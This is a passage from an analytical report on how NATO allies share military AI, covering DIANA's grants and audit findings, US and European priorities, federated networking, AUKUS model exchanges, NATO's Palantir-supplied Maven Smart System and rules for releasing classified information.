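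The test centres probably do more to reduce inequality. When NATO doubled the network in March 2024, it planned for 182 test centres in 28 member countries. A company whose own country has no suitable laboratory or test range may therefore be able to use one in another member country. DIANA awarded about €1 million for testing in 2024.

NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements* (2025) found that DIANA could not fully account for the money it gave companies. Companies were supposed to prove what they had paid for tests, but they supplied only their own invoices to DIANA, for exactly the amounts in their funding agreements. DIANA also paid out €7.4 million in first-stage grants and €3 million in second-stage grants without requiring financial reports, and its agreements gave it no right to audit the companies. The auditors warned that this raised the risk of misuse and fraud,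 although they did not report finding either.

DIANA agreed to require more financial reporting. It replied that companies mostly spend the first grant on taking part in the programme, which its staff monitor closely, and that it already paid the second grant in instalments tied to progress. It had accepted companies' own invoices when a test report showed that the work was done. This is a fair response on whether the companies did the work, but test reports do not show how much the tests cost.

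The auditors also objected to temporary staff voting on recruitment panels that led to 14 appointments. DIANA answered that when it opened in 2023, its managing director was the only permanent international civilian on the staff, so others had to help with hiring. The auditors kept their objection because DIANA's own board had approved rules against the practice. The auditors have found serious errors in DIANA's accounts every year since 2022. The first version of the 2024 accounts included about €10 million in loan proceeds that DIANA had not received that year. DIANA corrected the error, and the auditors then approved the accounts.

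An audit of this kind shows whether an organisation controls its money, but not whether the money helped less-prepared members. The size of the programme is more informative about that. At the standard rates, DIANA's 2026 grants total about €15 million for the annual group, €4.5 million for the Mission Track and €1 million for the ten companies working with Maven. The Pentagon's AI contracts, at roughly $800 million, are worth more than thirty times their combined value, and DIANA must also cover many other technologies. A grant of €100,000 would buy only a handful of advanced AI chips.

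DIANA is therefore unlikely to give any member a frontier model or a large data centre, but it could help with the small, specialised models that run on drones and laptops. An October 2026 agreement between DIANA and Ukraine opened the way to developing and testing technology together, which could help this work by giving companies from peaceful countries some of the battlefield experience they lack. The ten companies working with Maven may bring useful software to all of NATO's operational commands, but they will also make those commands more reliant on an American supplier's platform.

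### American speed and European safeguards

American leadership helped greatly in reaching agreement on NATO's six principles. According to Breaking Defense, the Biden administration promoted responsible military AI abroad, and its Pentagon built online guides to help officials develop safe and ethical systems, with versions for foreign allies published or in preparation. ICDS notes that Europeans assumed the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would continue to follow the shared principles.

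President Trump's second administration has put speed first. In National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, the president called for the armed forces to adopt frontier AI faster and for American models to be protected from Chinese influence. The Pentagon's new AI strategy has the same objectives. ICDS argues that the United States has cast aside many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy. It sees a cultural gap between American officials, who increasingly reject regulatory constraints, and Europeans, who do not value speed for its own sake and concentrate on making AI safe, transparent and accountable.

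Competition with China is the main reason for the American position. If a rival's forces adopt better AI first, they may plan and act faster, and an ally that is still reviewing its software could lose people and territory. Delay can also be dangerous because soldiers meanwhile use older tools with their own faults, and some defects in new software appear only in use. European governments have already accepted part of this argument by endorsing NATO's 24-month limit for adopting new products and agreeing that the review board should not slow adoption without good reason.

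The European case for safeguards starts with accountability for mistakes. A government that joins a strike on the wrong building has to explain to its parliament, and perhaps to a court, who made the decision and on what evidence. If it can't, it may lose public support for taking part in the operation, which matters in countries such as Germany, where most people oppose lethal autonomous weapons. Safeguards may also save time later, because officers are more likely to use software whose limits they understand.

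The two positions are partly compatible. NATO still listed all six principles in its November 2026 overview, and a force can adopt AI quickly and still test it. ICDS also wants Europe to build AI that does not depend on the United States, so it has some reason to stress the differences. The differences still matter in practice because the United States supplies much of the software. If American suppliers provide less evidence of how they tested a system, a European buyer has to run more tests itself, accept the system on trust or go without it. Large members can afford the extra tests more easily than small ones.

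### Keeping NATO and EU rules compatible

The EU's AI Act may also divide NATO's European members. Twenty-three of the alliance's 32 members belong to the EU. The Act excludes military uses, but Reynolds and Atalan expect it to affect military AI anyway, because many systems also have civilian uses.

DIANA's companies are especially likely to face this problem, since DIANA looks for products with both civilian and military uses. Suppose an Estonian company sells software that finds cracks in bridges from drone pictures, and then adapts it to find damage on military runways. EU law may apply to the civilian version, depending on how customers use it, while the military version has to satisfy NATO's principles and the rules of each ministry that buys it. If officials ask for different test records in each case, the company has to do some of the work twice. A large contractor can handle the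 extra work more easily than a firm with twenty employees.

The GLOBSEC US Foundation, a transatlantic security think tank, attributes the risk to NATO and the EU having different priorities. NATO mainly wants interoperability, because its forces have to fight alongside American, British and Turkish units whatever equipment each has bought. The EU puts more weight on sovereignty, industrial capacity and control over critical technology, because European forces depend on American cloud services, computing power and software. Both aims are reasonable, and Europe could be a stronger ally if it had more capacity of its own.

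GLOBSEC's main fear is "unmanaged decoupling", in which NATO and the EU build separate systems without coordination and allies discover in a crisis that the systems do not work together. It expects decisions over the next two to three years to determine whether this happens. To prevent it, GLOBSEC proposes "responsibility by design", which means building safeguards into a system from the start. NATO and the EU could share a baseline of these safeguards while keeping their separate powers.

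This is a forecast, and GLOBSEC gives no example of different rules having already made an allied operation fail. The danger is still plausible, because Reynolds and Atalan also found little contact between NATO and the EU on AI standards. A published NATO certification standard would make the remedy easier. EU officials could compare its requirements with their own, and companies could see where one set of test records would satisfy both sets of requirements.

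## Choosing what to share: results, a common platform, linked systems or the models

Allies that agree on rules for AI still have to decide what to share. A well-equipped ally can send the others only its finished results. The allies can all use one hosted platform, or each can keep its own systems and exchange data through common standards. They can also share trained models for each country to run itself. The choice determines how much computing power the weakest member needs and how much it can still do when the connection fails.

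### Four ways to share

Sharing results requires the least equipment. The owner of a sensor runs the raw data through its own software and transmits a position, speed, time and label for each aircraft or vehicle. If the owner sends 200 reports of 100 bytes each every ten seconds, they take up 16 kilobits a second. Video from a single drone, at 4 megabits a second, takes up 250 times as much.

NATO forces already share data this way through Link 16, a secure battlefield standard. *NATO's digital arsenal*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, explains that a Patriot battery or a frigate turns its radar echoes into confirmed tracks and shares only the tracks. It discards any echo it cannot identify, although another ally's radar may have picked up the same object.

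Suppose clutter is a thousand times more likely than a drone at a given spot, and a certain faint echo is twenty times more likely if a drone is there. One such echo leaves the odds at fifty to one against a drone, so the crew ignores it. But if three crews with independent radars each keep the same faint echo instead of discarding it, the echoes can be combined. Together they multiply the odds by 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000, which makes a drone eight times more likely than clutter.

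A sender can reduce the problem without releasing raw data. *AUKUS sees the sea not everyone will*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggests giving such partners confidence levels and ways to question an assessment.

On a hosted platform, members send data and questions to shared servers, which run the models and return the answers. NATO's own commands use the Maven Smart System this way. A poorly equipped member gets strong tools cheaply, but it needs a steady connection and must trust the people who administer the servers.

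In a federated system, countries link their national systems through agreed connections, and each country keeps control of its own system. Each country's software translates data into a common format before sending it. The country decides what leaves its system and can keep working with its own data if the connection fails.

An ally that shares a model sends a file of trained parameters, along with the software that handles its inputs and outputs. The recipient runs the model in its own country, so its data need not leave. At 4 megabits a second, a 35-gigabyte language model would take about 19 hours to send, while a 20-megabyte detection model for a drone would take 40 seconds. Sharing a model is riskier for the owner than the other arrangements, because the owner cannot recall copies and an enemy who captures a drone may recover the model on board.

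| Arrangement | Compute the weakest member needs | Who sees raw data | Who controls updates | What happens when links fail | Who can check the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished results | Almost none | The sender | The sender | New results stop and the last ones go out of date | The sender; recipients can only compare results with their own sensors |
| Hosted platform | A terminal | The host's administrators and any users with permission | Whoever runs the platform | Users who are cut off lose the tools | Users can check answers against data they may see; only the host can test the whole system |
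| Linked systems | A server, or space on an ally's | The owner and any ally to which it sends them | Each country for its software; all members for the common standard | Each country continues with its own data | Each ally can analyse what it receives, but not the processing behind another's results |
| Exchanged models | Enough for inference, and more for retraining | Each country sees its own; the developers see the training data | The owner issues new versions; the recipient decides when to install them | The model keeps running but misses updates | The recipient can test it on its own data, but needs training records to trace some faults |

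In practice, it can be less clear who controls updates. ECFR cites the Government Reference Architecture, American software that lets drones from different manufacturers work together. It is nominally open source, but the US Air Force manages its updates and distribution, and developers at two European drone manufacturers said they could not see substantial parts of the code. ECFR wants an independent multinational authority to certify and distribute such software. Two manufacturers are a small sample, but alliance members have less control over a shared standard if one of them also owns the software that implements it.

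### Federated Mission Networking

NATO's main effort to link national systems grew out of the war in Afghanistan, where allied contingents had arrived with separate networks. The Afghan Mission Network joined these networks in a common system for information up to Secret level. According to Finabel (2026), a cooperation body for European armies, it was the first formal system that let troops from one NATO country view sensor feeds or reports from another country's equipment.

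*Lessons Learned from the Afghan Mission Network* (Serena, Porche and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the project for the US Army through interviews with its developers and maintainers. The allies first had to relax some security rules and reduce the number of separate networks. Engineers then organised the data around "mission threads", step-by-step descriptions of soldiers' tasks in the field. They tested changes at facilities outside Afghanistan so troops could continue their missions.

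The network came late in the war. In Federal News Network's *DoD learns important lesson in developing coalition network*, Rear Admiral David Simpson, of the Pentagon's network agency, says he does not want to wait eight years for one in the next crisis. In 2012 NATO therefore launched Federated Mission Networking (FMN), a permanent set of standards, procedures and tests that allies can use to build a new network for each operation. The aim is to let forces connect on the first day.

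NATO's *What is FMN?* defines a federation as an association without a hierarchy, in which each participant controls its own capabilities but follows arrangements agreed in advance. NATO's Military Committee, which represents the members' armed forces, gives overall direction. A management group works on the standards with 43 countries and other affiliates, according to *A New Vision for Mission Partner Networking* from AFCEA, an association of military communications specialists. Specifications come in batches called spirals, which Posey and Stenzel describe as defined periods, each with a specified degree of interoperability.

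NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Federated Mission Networking* sets out several levels of participation in FMN. A full "mission network element" brings its own infrastructure and enough essential services to support itself. An "extension" has infrastructure but may lack some of those services. A "hosted user" can provide neither and uses somebody else's equipment. An ally without a server can therefore join, but it depends on its host much as it would on a common platform.

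Countries test their systems at an annual exercise called CWIX. The 2026 event in Bydgoszcz, Poland, brought together more than 4,000 people from 46 countries for three weeks (NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2026). They ran over 30,000 tests on more than 600 capabilities (NATO Joint Force Training Centre, *CWIX 2026. Interoperability That Delivers*). NATO gives no pass rate but says some systems worked as intended and others had problems that appeared once engineers connected them. Another exercise, Steadfast Cobalt, builds and tests a shared mission network. Nearly 250 specialists from NCIA, NATO's communications agency, supported one edition in 2026.

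### Why linking systems has been slow

After more than a decade, allies still cannot count on their systems connecting. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, head of AI in the task force that runs NATO's Maven, called FMN "incremental, really hard progress" in AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. Lubecke's team promotes a faster approach, so it has an interest in the comparison. But NATO's own equipment has lagged too. In October 2025 the alliance was looking for ways to bring some deployable communications systems up to FMN's fifth spiral, according to NCIA's *DCIS FMN Spiral-4 and Spiral 5 Compliancy* (2025).

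Much of the delay comes from FMN's design, because dozens of governments have to agree on each spiral and then each fund upgrades to their own systems. HCSS's *Securing the Digital Backbone* (2025), a Dutch think tank study partly funded by Microsoft, finds that governments frequently neglect interoperability in favour of national preferences. Microsoft sells cloud services and could gain from more shared infrastructure, but the finding fits the record. A delay in one component can also hold up the rest, and AFCEA lists delays in multinational development as a risk to FMN.

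NATO has limited means of making its members move faster. Under its digital strategy of January 2026, it advises and encourages members to follow its principles and objectives, but requires them to do so only when they join a federated network for consultation or a NATO-led operation. The rule is stricter for forces assigned to the alliance's supreme commander in Europe, because those forces' systems must meet FMN specifications on an agreed timetable. NATO also wants platforms on which allies can share computing resources, which would help smaller members if a larger one contributed some of its own.

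The United States, the best-equipped ally, has not solved the problem at home either. An American officer complained at a conference in June 2026 that the US military had 11 separate secret networks on the Hawaiian island of Oahu alone. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who directs the Pentagon's network agency, argued there that nobody knows who will belong to the next coalition and that its membership may change during the fighting. This uncertainty is a good reason to agree standards in advance instead of building a new network for each group of partners. Setting standards is still difficult for AI in particular, because developers can change a model within weeks while governments take years to agree a spiral.

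### How AUKUS exchanges models

AUKUS has tried sharing the models. On 28 April 2023, officials from Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States watched a group of drones and ground vehicles detect and track military targets in a trial at Upavon airfield in England. The three countries had developed the models together. During the trial they exchanged models and used them on one another's drones, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023).

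They also retrained models while the drones were flying, which the department counted among several world firsts. The defence publication Janes (2023) adds that the updates included new targets. This is useful when an enemy introduces a vehicle that the models weren't trained to recognise. If one ally has pictures of it, the others can receive an updated model without landing their drones or collecting their own pictures.

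A later trial in Australia tested how well robotic vehicles withstood attack. American and British vehicles carried out missions such as scouting a route while Australia subjected them to electronic warfare, lasers and interference with satellite navigation. The UK government's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration*, published in February 2024, also reports that defence ministers planned to bring the technology from the Upavon trial into national programmes that year.

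The partners repeated the exchange at Project Convergence, a US-hosted exercise. Several drones from each country flew in the same airspace, and a joint team retrained models and installed them on the aircraft. A human operator could use the system to locate, disable and destroy targets on the ground. However, the UK government promised in *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*, from August 2024, to put the technology on national equipment only "once proven", so the ministers' timetable was already in doubt. The announcements of these trials show that the exchange is technically possible, but they give no detection rates, false-alarm rates or retraining times, so they do not show how well the models worked on another country's drones.

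Shared algorithms have come closer to regular use on maritime patrol aircraft. Crews on these aircraft hunt submarines by dropping sonobuoys, floating devices that listen underwater and send back what they pick up. In December 2023 the UK government's *Dstl AI success with AUKUS* announced that British algorithms had processed data on American patrol aircraft for the first time. According to MarineLink's *AUKUS Defense Ministers Agree to Bolster Security*, the AUKUS defence ministers said they would deploy common algorithms on aircraft including the P-8A to process sonobuoy data from all three countries.

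The first use on an Australian P-8A followed in July 2025, during Exercise Talisman Sabre. Getting from the American aircraft to the Australian one took about 19 months, even though both countries fly the same type. The Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements* describes the algorithms as a joint product of the three countries that finds and identifies submarines faster than human operators could alone, but gives no figure for the improvement. The smaller partners could benefit greatly. According to the Australian Naval Institute, the United States operates 120 of these aircraft, Australia 12 and the United Kingdom nine, and the new algorithm lets each country process data from the others' buoys.

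Cooperation continued in September 2026, when the British government announced a partnership on AI and autonomy between its Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's AI office, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). All three AUKUS countries then tried out autonomous and crewed systems at sea, Singsit reported in October in *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California* (2026). *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), from the Australian think tank ASPI, says AUKUS has important mechanisms for cooperation but expects people to judge it by what it delivers. AUKUS is an easy case for exchanging models, since its members are all in the Five Eyes and none is as short of compute as NATO's weakest members.

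### Using existing agreements to exchange models

Allies need legal permission to exchange models. In the CSET paper *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, Stanley-Lockman (2021) argues that the United States could start with agreements it already has. At the time, it had test and evaluation agreements with 11 countries. These let governments pay to use one another's test sites, assign staff to them and exchange the resulting data. Starting with these agreements is cheaper than setting up a joint test centre, which would need a shared budget. They could also provide better evidence of a model's reliability, because a model that works on an unfamiliar range in another country is more likely to work elsewhere.

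Stanley-Lockman also points to memoranda on defence procurement, which can include annexes specifying the technical data two countries may exchange. A 1970 annex between the United States and Israel included methods of software development. Allies could begin with something similarly harmless and move on to sensor data as trust grows. The Pentagon took a cautious first step of this kind in 2019, when it agreed to work with Singapore on AI for disaster relief.

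These agreements allow exchanges but do not require them. A government may withhold test results that reveal weaknesses in its systems. It may also lack the right to share them, because most American defence contracts leave data rights with the contractor. Japan and South Korea had no test agreement with the United States when Stanley-Lockman wrote. The paper predates ChatGPT, but its point about contractors matters more now that private companies own the leading models.

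### A decision for three allies

Suppose three allies defend the same border and want AI to find mobile missile launchers and help plan a response. Alder has large data centres. Birch has one national server with eight AI chips. Cedar has only field laptops and a radio link that carries 1 megabit a second.

Alder offers to process everything and send back results. Cedar's link can easily receive them but cannot send live video from even one drone. A common platform on Alder's servers would also need Cedar to send its video, and Birch's government refuses to put intercepted communications there. Linking national systems would suit Alder and Birch, but Cedar has no server to link. Exchanging models would let Cedar analyse video on its drones and laptops but would not help with large planning jobs. Comparing 1,000 plans, which took 54 chips for a day in the earlier example, would occupy Birch's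 eight chips for almost a week.

The allies therefore choose an arrangement for each task. Alder gives the others a small detection model, which Cedar runs on its drones. As a hosted user of Birch's server, Cedar sends it the detections and a few still pictures. Birch combines them with its intercepts and passes its conclusions, but not the intercepts, to Alder through a common standard. Alder hosts the planning tool for all three. If jamming cuts Cedar off, its crews can still find launchers and store their reports until the link returns. If Birch loses contact with Alder, it can still compare a few plans on its own server.

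If the three only wanted warning of approaching aircraft, Alder's results might be enough, and if Birch trusted Alder with its intercepts, more of the work could move to the platform. But an alliance with several tasks will usually end up with a mixture of these arrangements, because the tasks differ in how much data they use, how secret that data is and how much computation they need. For example, NATO runs Maven for its own commands while national forces connect through FMN, and AUKUS shares both algorithms and sonobuoy data.

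The mixture takes more work to maintain. Cedar's laptops may still have last month's model after Alder has updated its own, which is one more reason to record the model version behind each detection. The allies also have to be careful about treating reports as independent. If all three use Alder's model, it may mistake the same type of lorry for a launcher in each country's pictures, and an officer could take the same error repeated three times for confirmation. Multiplying the odds, as in the radar example, works only when the sources do not share their mistakes. Birch therefore has a reason to keep a second model from another developer, even if it is weaker than Alder's.

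## NATO's Maven Smart System: one platform for the whole command

NATO's own commands share one hosted platform, the Maven Smart System, which the alliance bought from Palantir, an American data software company.

The system comes from the Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in 2017, when American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against working on military AI, and Palantir became the main industry partner. The project's first software searched video for objects. The Maven Smart System followed in 2021, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension*, and combines classified and public data in one searchable database.

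### From a sensor report to a commander's screen

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* is the fullest public description of the system, but it covers the American version. NATO bought the same product and connected it to different data, so its version probably follows the same main steps. Suppose a satellite photographs a forest clearing where an ally's radar has just reported a vehicle.

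The platform first has to read the picture and the radar report from the systems that hold them. The US command for the Middle East had connected 179 data sources to its Maven by 2024. NATO had connected 15 systems by June 2026, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026). Lieutenant Colonel Lubecke, the task force's head of AI, gives the example of combining data from NATO's targeting system, its intelligence software and its operations centre.

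One report might give a map grid reference and local time, while the other gives latitude, longitude and Greenwich time. The platform translates both into a common data model, which engineers call an ontology. In this model, a vehicle is an object with a type, position, time and source, and the software can link both reports to it if they match closely enough. An incorrect match could make two vehicles appear as one. The platform also keeps any limits the supplying country put on its data, such as a ban on using an image for targeting.

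AI then searches the picture. In the American version, a detection model draws a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst confirms or rejects it. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts.

A language model lets an officer ask questions in ordinary words, such as which vehicles have moved towards the border since Monday. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US satellite imagery agency, says such models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections. The American version has relied on Claude, from the US company Anthropic. NATO's version works with models from France's Mistral and America's Meta, according to *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), published by SHAPE,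 the military headquarters of Allied Command Operations in Belgium.

Finally, an application presents the data for a particular job. In American demonstrations, a user selects a detected target, compares the distance, fuel and time for each weapon that could reach it, orders a strike and watches the result. Another officer could use the same data to see which units are short of supplies. NATO staff can build applications themselves, and firms from France, Germany, Finland and the United Kingdom have connected their own tools. DIANA received 425 applications to build more tools and chose ten companies.

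### From purchase to full accreditation

NATO's communications agency concluded the purchase on 25 March 2025, six months after the alliance formally set out its requirements, and did not disclose the price. Rozouvan (2025), in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, reports that the process was one of the fastest in NATO's history and that no other supplier competed. SHAPE justified the choice by saying Maven was already "active and proven" in nine NATO countries. That is a reasonable argument for speed, but without rival bids, outsiders cannot tell whether another product would have been better or cheaper. NATO also bought Maven before formally testing it with other allied systems. It planned only a demonstration at the CWIX exercise a few months later, which an official attributed to technical reasons.

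Commands began using the software that spring. In August 2025 NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, trained some of its staff to use it in the centre's exercises. By March 2026 the software was working at SHAPE and at the joint command in Brunssum in the Netherlands, and the joint command in Norfolk, in the United States, was due to receive it next. Vice Admiral James Morley, Norfolk's deputy commander, was still cautious, saying in *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System* (Rozouvan, 2026), "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us."

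The system also needed accreditation, formal permission to run on classified networks. It received initial accreditation after about six months and full accreditation after about a year. On 22 June 2026 it reached what SHAPE calls "full technical operational capability". *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) omits "technical", while Forces News' November article *Melting the frozen middle* calls the same year's milestone "initial operating capability".

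SHAPE's word "technical" is probably the most accurate. NATO's communications agency confirmed that the system met Allied Command Operations' requirements, but SHAPE still had to extend it across the subordinate headquarters. The published test results are also limited. The German general who commands the Joint Warfare Centre said that exercise Steadfast Deterrence tested functions that automated the exercise script and the opposing force's responses. These functions make exercises easier to run, but testing them does not show how well Maven would help a commander in a war.

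Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs the task force, says the system has more than 10,000 users. He put the number of new applications at just under 50 in early June and more than 50 at the end of the month. The programme, which is the source of these figures, doesn't say how many users log in each day, and an application can be anything from a simple dashboard to a planning tool. David also told Forces News that senior commanders support Maven but many mid-ranking officers would rather keep using PowerPoint. Headquarters have therefore probably changed how they work less than the number of accounts suggests.

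### NATO's version and national versions

Forces News reports that all 32 member countries have access to Maven and that it is available to everyone in Allied Command Operations, but this does not mean that 32 national armies use it. A Portuguese officer posted to Brunssum can use NATO's version, while a brigade in Portugal depends on whatever its own defence ministry has bought.

The United States has its own, much larger version. CSIS estimates that it has roughly 80,000 users, assuming the growth rate Palantir reports has continued. It is less clear which other members use Maven. SHAPE's spokesperson did not name the nine countries mentioned in 2025, and some of them may use it only for particular operations. Gray's *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* (2026) reports that several European armed forces use Maven and that Germany and France do not. The Netherlands uses some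 Palantir software but is looking for a European replacement.

A national Maven and NATO's Maven don't automatically share data. A government can attach conditions to what it sends, and NATO staff build those conditions into the alliance's system. The two systems exchange information using common standards. David says that NATO's version complies with NATO standards 4774 and 4778, which specify how to format security labels and attach them to data. A country without Maven can follow the same standards, so it can contribute without buying from Palantir. Two countries with the same product probably have less translation to do, because their data models are more alike.

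Much of this network is unfinished. David said in June that the team was working to connect sensors and weapons across all member countries, a much larger job than the cross-border drone test planned for 2026.

Allies can also work as guests on the American version. Maven can limit each user to the data their role and clearance allow, which helped NATO members take part in an American exercise in 2023. The United States decides what its guests can see and for how long.

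### CSET's study of coalition operations

In September 2026 Probasco, Mayo and Kahn assessed what decision support systems could do for allied forces in CSET's *Coalition Operations*. They examined four uses, with Maven as the example throughout:

- giving allies a common picture of the battlefield
- supporting coalition decisions about targets
- speeding up foreign disclosure, the process of approving secret information for release to other countries
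- translating between languages

All four uses address old problems. Coalition staffs have used "enormous spreadsheets" to track national caveats, the limits each country sets on the use of its forces or information. Language barriers have contributed to incidents in which people nearly died. CSET found advantages in each use, and some American commands already use Maven for this work.

An evaluation of use cases can show where software should help, but it does not measure how much faster or safer an allied operation became. Maven is also unusually well supported, and a system with less money and fewer senior supporters might have more technical problems. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), an earlier paper in the same series, explains that Maven was its baseline because the researchers had the most direct access to it.

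CSET's main finding is that the remaining obstacles are chiefly political or bureaucratic. Governments restrict what they share, apply different technical and security standards, and distrust one another or the software. More recently, allied governments have faced a backlash at home over contracts with American technology companies, and many have become less sure of American support. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco reached a similar conclusion about the US military. They studied ammunition supply and air mission planning, and found that writing the software would be easier than getting the data, much of which is in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. An alliance has this problem in every member country, and its members must also agree on what data to share across borders.

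NATO accredited Maven faster than these obstacles would suggest. Full accreditation took a year, which CSET compares with the 18 months that the process can take on American networks. This is encouraging, but it compares one NATO project with a long American case, not an average. Maven had also run on American classified networks for years, so NATO's reviewers may have had less to discover. Their approval covers only NATO's network, and each ally still decides what to connect to its own.

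### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven is that it let a cell of roughly 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps match the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war with the benefit of more than 2,000 staff. The claim comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the corps, which developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise.

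The comparison concerns the efficiency of targeting, from finding and identifying a target to assigning it to a unit that can fire. The exercises started with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Because the system is in operational use, Probasco does not publish the number of targets, the time each one took or the errors in either case, so readers cannot check that the two performances matched.

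Maven could plausibly save a lot of staff time. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, told an interviewer that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If software did all the collecting, one person could do as much analysis as about 33 did before. Automatic detection might account for the rest of a hundredfold gain. But Cukor has an obvious interest in the project's reputation, and his percentages seem more like an impression than a measurement.

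The two headcounts may also cover different groups. The 20 are the cell itself, while the 2,000 seem to include staff who supported the cell from outside. At least 21 companies helped develop Maven for the exercises, and their engineers are not counted in the 20. The 2003 cell was also fighting a war, and it had older sensors and slower networks, so some of the improvement since then did not come from Maven.

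Others have repeated the claim more loosely, without new tests. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that 20 people did work that had required 2,000, but they don't mention practice targets. AIN's *NATO acquires the Palantir military AI system* (2025) gives the figure as 20 to 50 soldiers in place of hundreds or thousands. The AIN article also refers to a New York Times report that using the system in Ukraine had shown the Americans how limited the technology was.

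This evidence comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, not an alliance. The corps has one chain of command, one government's secrecy rules and one set of instructions on force. Suppose a coalition spends ten hours finding and preparing a target, then two more getting information released and obtaining national approvals. If software makes the first part a hundred times faster, that part takes six minutes, but the whole process still takes just over two hours, which is about six times faster than before.

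Army leaders also hope that Maven will allow 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target. In a cell of 20 people, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. A single country can decide whether that is enough time, but several allies would all have to accept it before they could work together at that pace.

### How much control NATO has

David says that NATO has "full sovereignty" over its Maven. NATO owns the data, stores it on its own servers in its own data centre, and controls all updates. Palantir's Fiona Bradley told AFCEA that the alliance also owns the software and that its own personnel operate it. In October 2026, after disruptions to Ukraine's Starlink satellite service had alarmed European governments, Palantir's European head, Louis Mosley, told Reuters that neither the company nor the US government could switch Maven off.

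These assurances answer some of the criticism. In April 2026 the head of Germany's cyber command ruled out buying Maven, calling it "inconceivable" to let a private company's employees into the national military database. Mosley replied that each customer decides whether Palantir's staff take part at all, and that any who do are security-cleared citizens of the country concerned. If NATO's staff really can run the system alone, a dispute with Washington would not shut it down immediately.

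Maintaining software is harder than running it, though, because engineers need the source code, the instructions that programmers write, to change a program. Bradley says that NATO owns the software but does not specify whether NATO holds that code or may alter it. Without the code, NATO could refuse an update from Palantir but could not write its own. In a long dispute, it could keep an old version running, but newly discovered security flaws would go unrepaired. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre (2025) described the software as "developed, delivered and implemented by Palantir", and David says that Palantir's engineers still provide it.

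Detection models need upkeep too. During the Scarlet Dragon exercises, soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and they quickly improved it with the developers' help. NATO's task force had eight people in mid-2026 and planned to double. Sixteen people could manage contracts, connections and access rights, but they could hardly replace the engineers behind a platform of this size.

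The Pentagon learned in 2026 how hard it is to replace an AI supplier. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon ordered its contractors to stop using the model on Pentagon work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had depended on a single AI vendor and could not easily bring in others, because connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work. NATO is better protected against this problem because its Maven already supports models from more than one developer, though it has only one supplier for the platform itself.

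Leaving that supplier will also get harder with time. David expected hundreds of people to be building applications by the end of 2026. NATO could take its data to a new platform, but staff might have to rebuild the applications and the connections to other systems.

NATO still has good reasons to accept some dependence. Its top commander, the American general Alexus Grynkewich, says he has not yet found another system that can combine such varied data as flexibly. Some European officials agree that no European product yet matches Palantir's scale and experience, according to The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*. France, Germany and the Netherlands are nevertheless pursuing European systems for their own forces.

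NATO has good control over where its data sits and who uses Maven, but it has not shown that it can repair and develop the software without Palantir, so "full sovereignty" is too strong a description. An exercise in which NATO's own staff ran Maven for several months, and had to fix a serious fault without Palantir's help, would do more to settle the question than further assurances from NATO or the company.

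## Deciding which ally may see what: data labels, disclosure and the Five Eyes

NATO decides who can log in to its Maven Smart System, but the country that supplies a report decides which of those users may read it. A Danish analyst and an American one can therefore search for the same vehicle and get different results.

### Classification, releasability and originator control

Classification ranks information by the harm its disclosure would do. NATO uses four levels (Restricted, Confidential, Secret and Cosmic Top Secret), and readers generally need clearance for the level of the document. Releasability markings also limit which countries may see it. An American report marked NOFORN, for example, is closed to all foreign nationals, even a Canadian with the highest clearance.

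Under originator control, the country that supplied the information decides who else may see it and how they may use it. NATO members accepted a version of this rule in a 1997 agreement on the security of information. They promised to use one another's classified material only for the purposes of the North Atlantic Treaty and to get the originator's consent before passing it to anyone outside the alliance.

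An officer who wants to send a Norwegian report to a partner has to ask Norway first, which slows everyone down. But if Norway had no say over where its reports went, it would probably share fewer of them.

Countries outside NATO need their own agreement. According to NATO (2026), Moldova concluded an arrangement on 19 November 2026 that will help protect the exchange of classified information. Such an arrangement makes exchange safer but does not determine which secrets either side will send.

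### How Five Eyes sharing differs from NATO sharing

The 1946 British-American agreement on signals intelligence, declassified in 2010, provided for the unrestricted exchange of intercepts and the work done on them. Either side could exclude something only with the other's consent, and both intended to keep exceptions to a minimum. In principle, then, a Five Eyes agency needs a reason to withhold signals intelligence. The agreement covers only communications intelligence, so satellite pictures and agents' reports depend on other arrangements. NATO's 1997 agreement, by contrast, protects whatever a member shares but does not require it to share anything.

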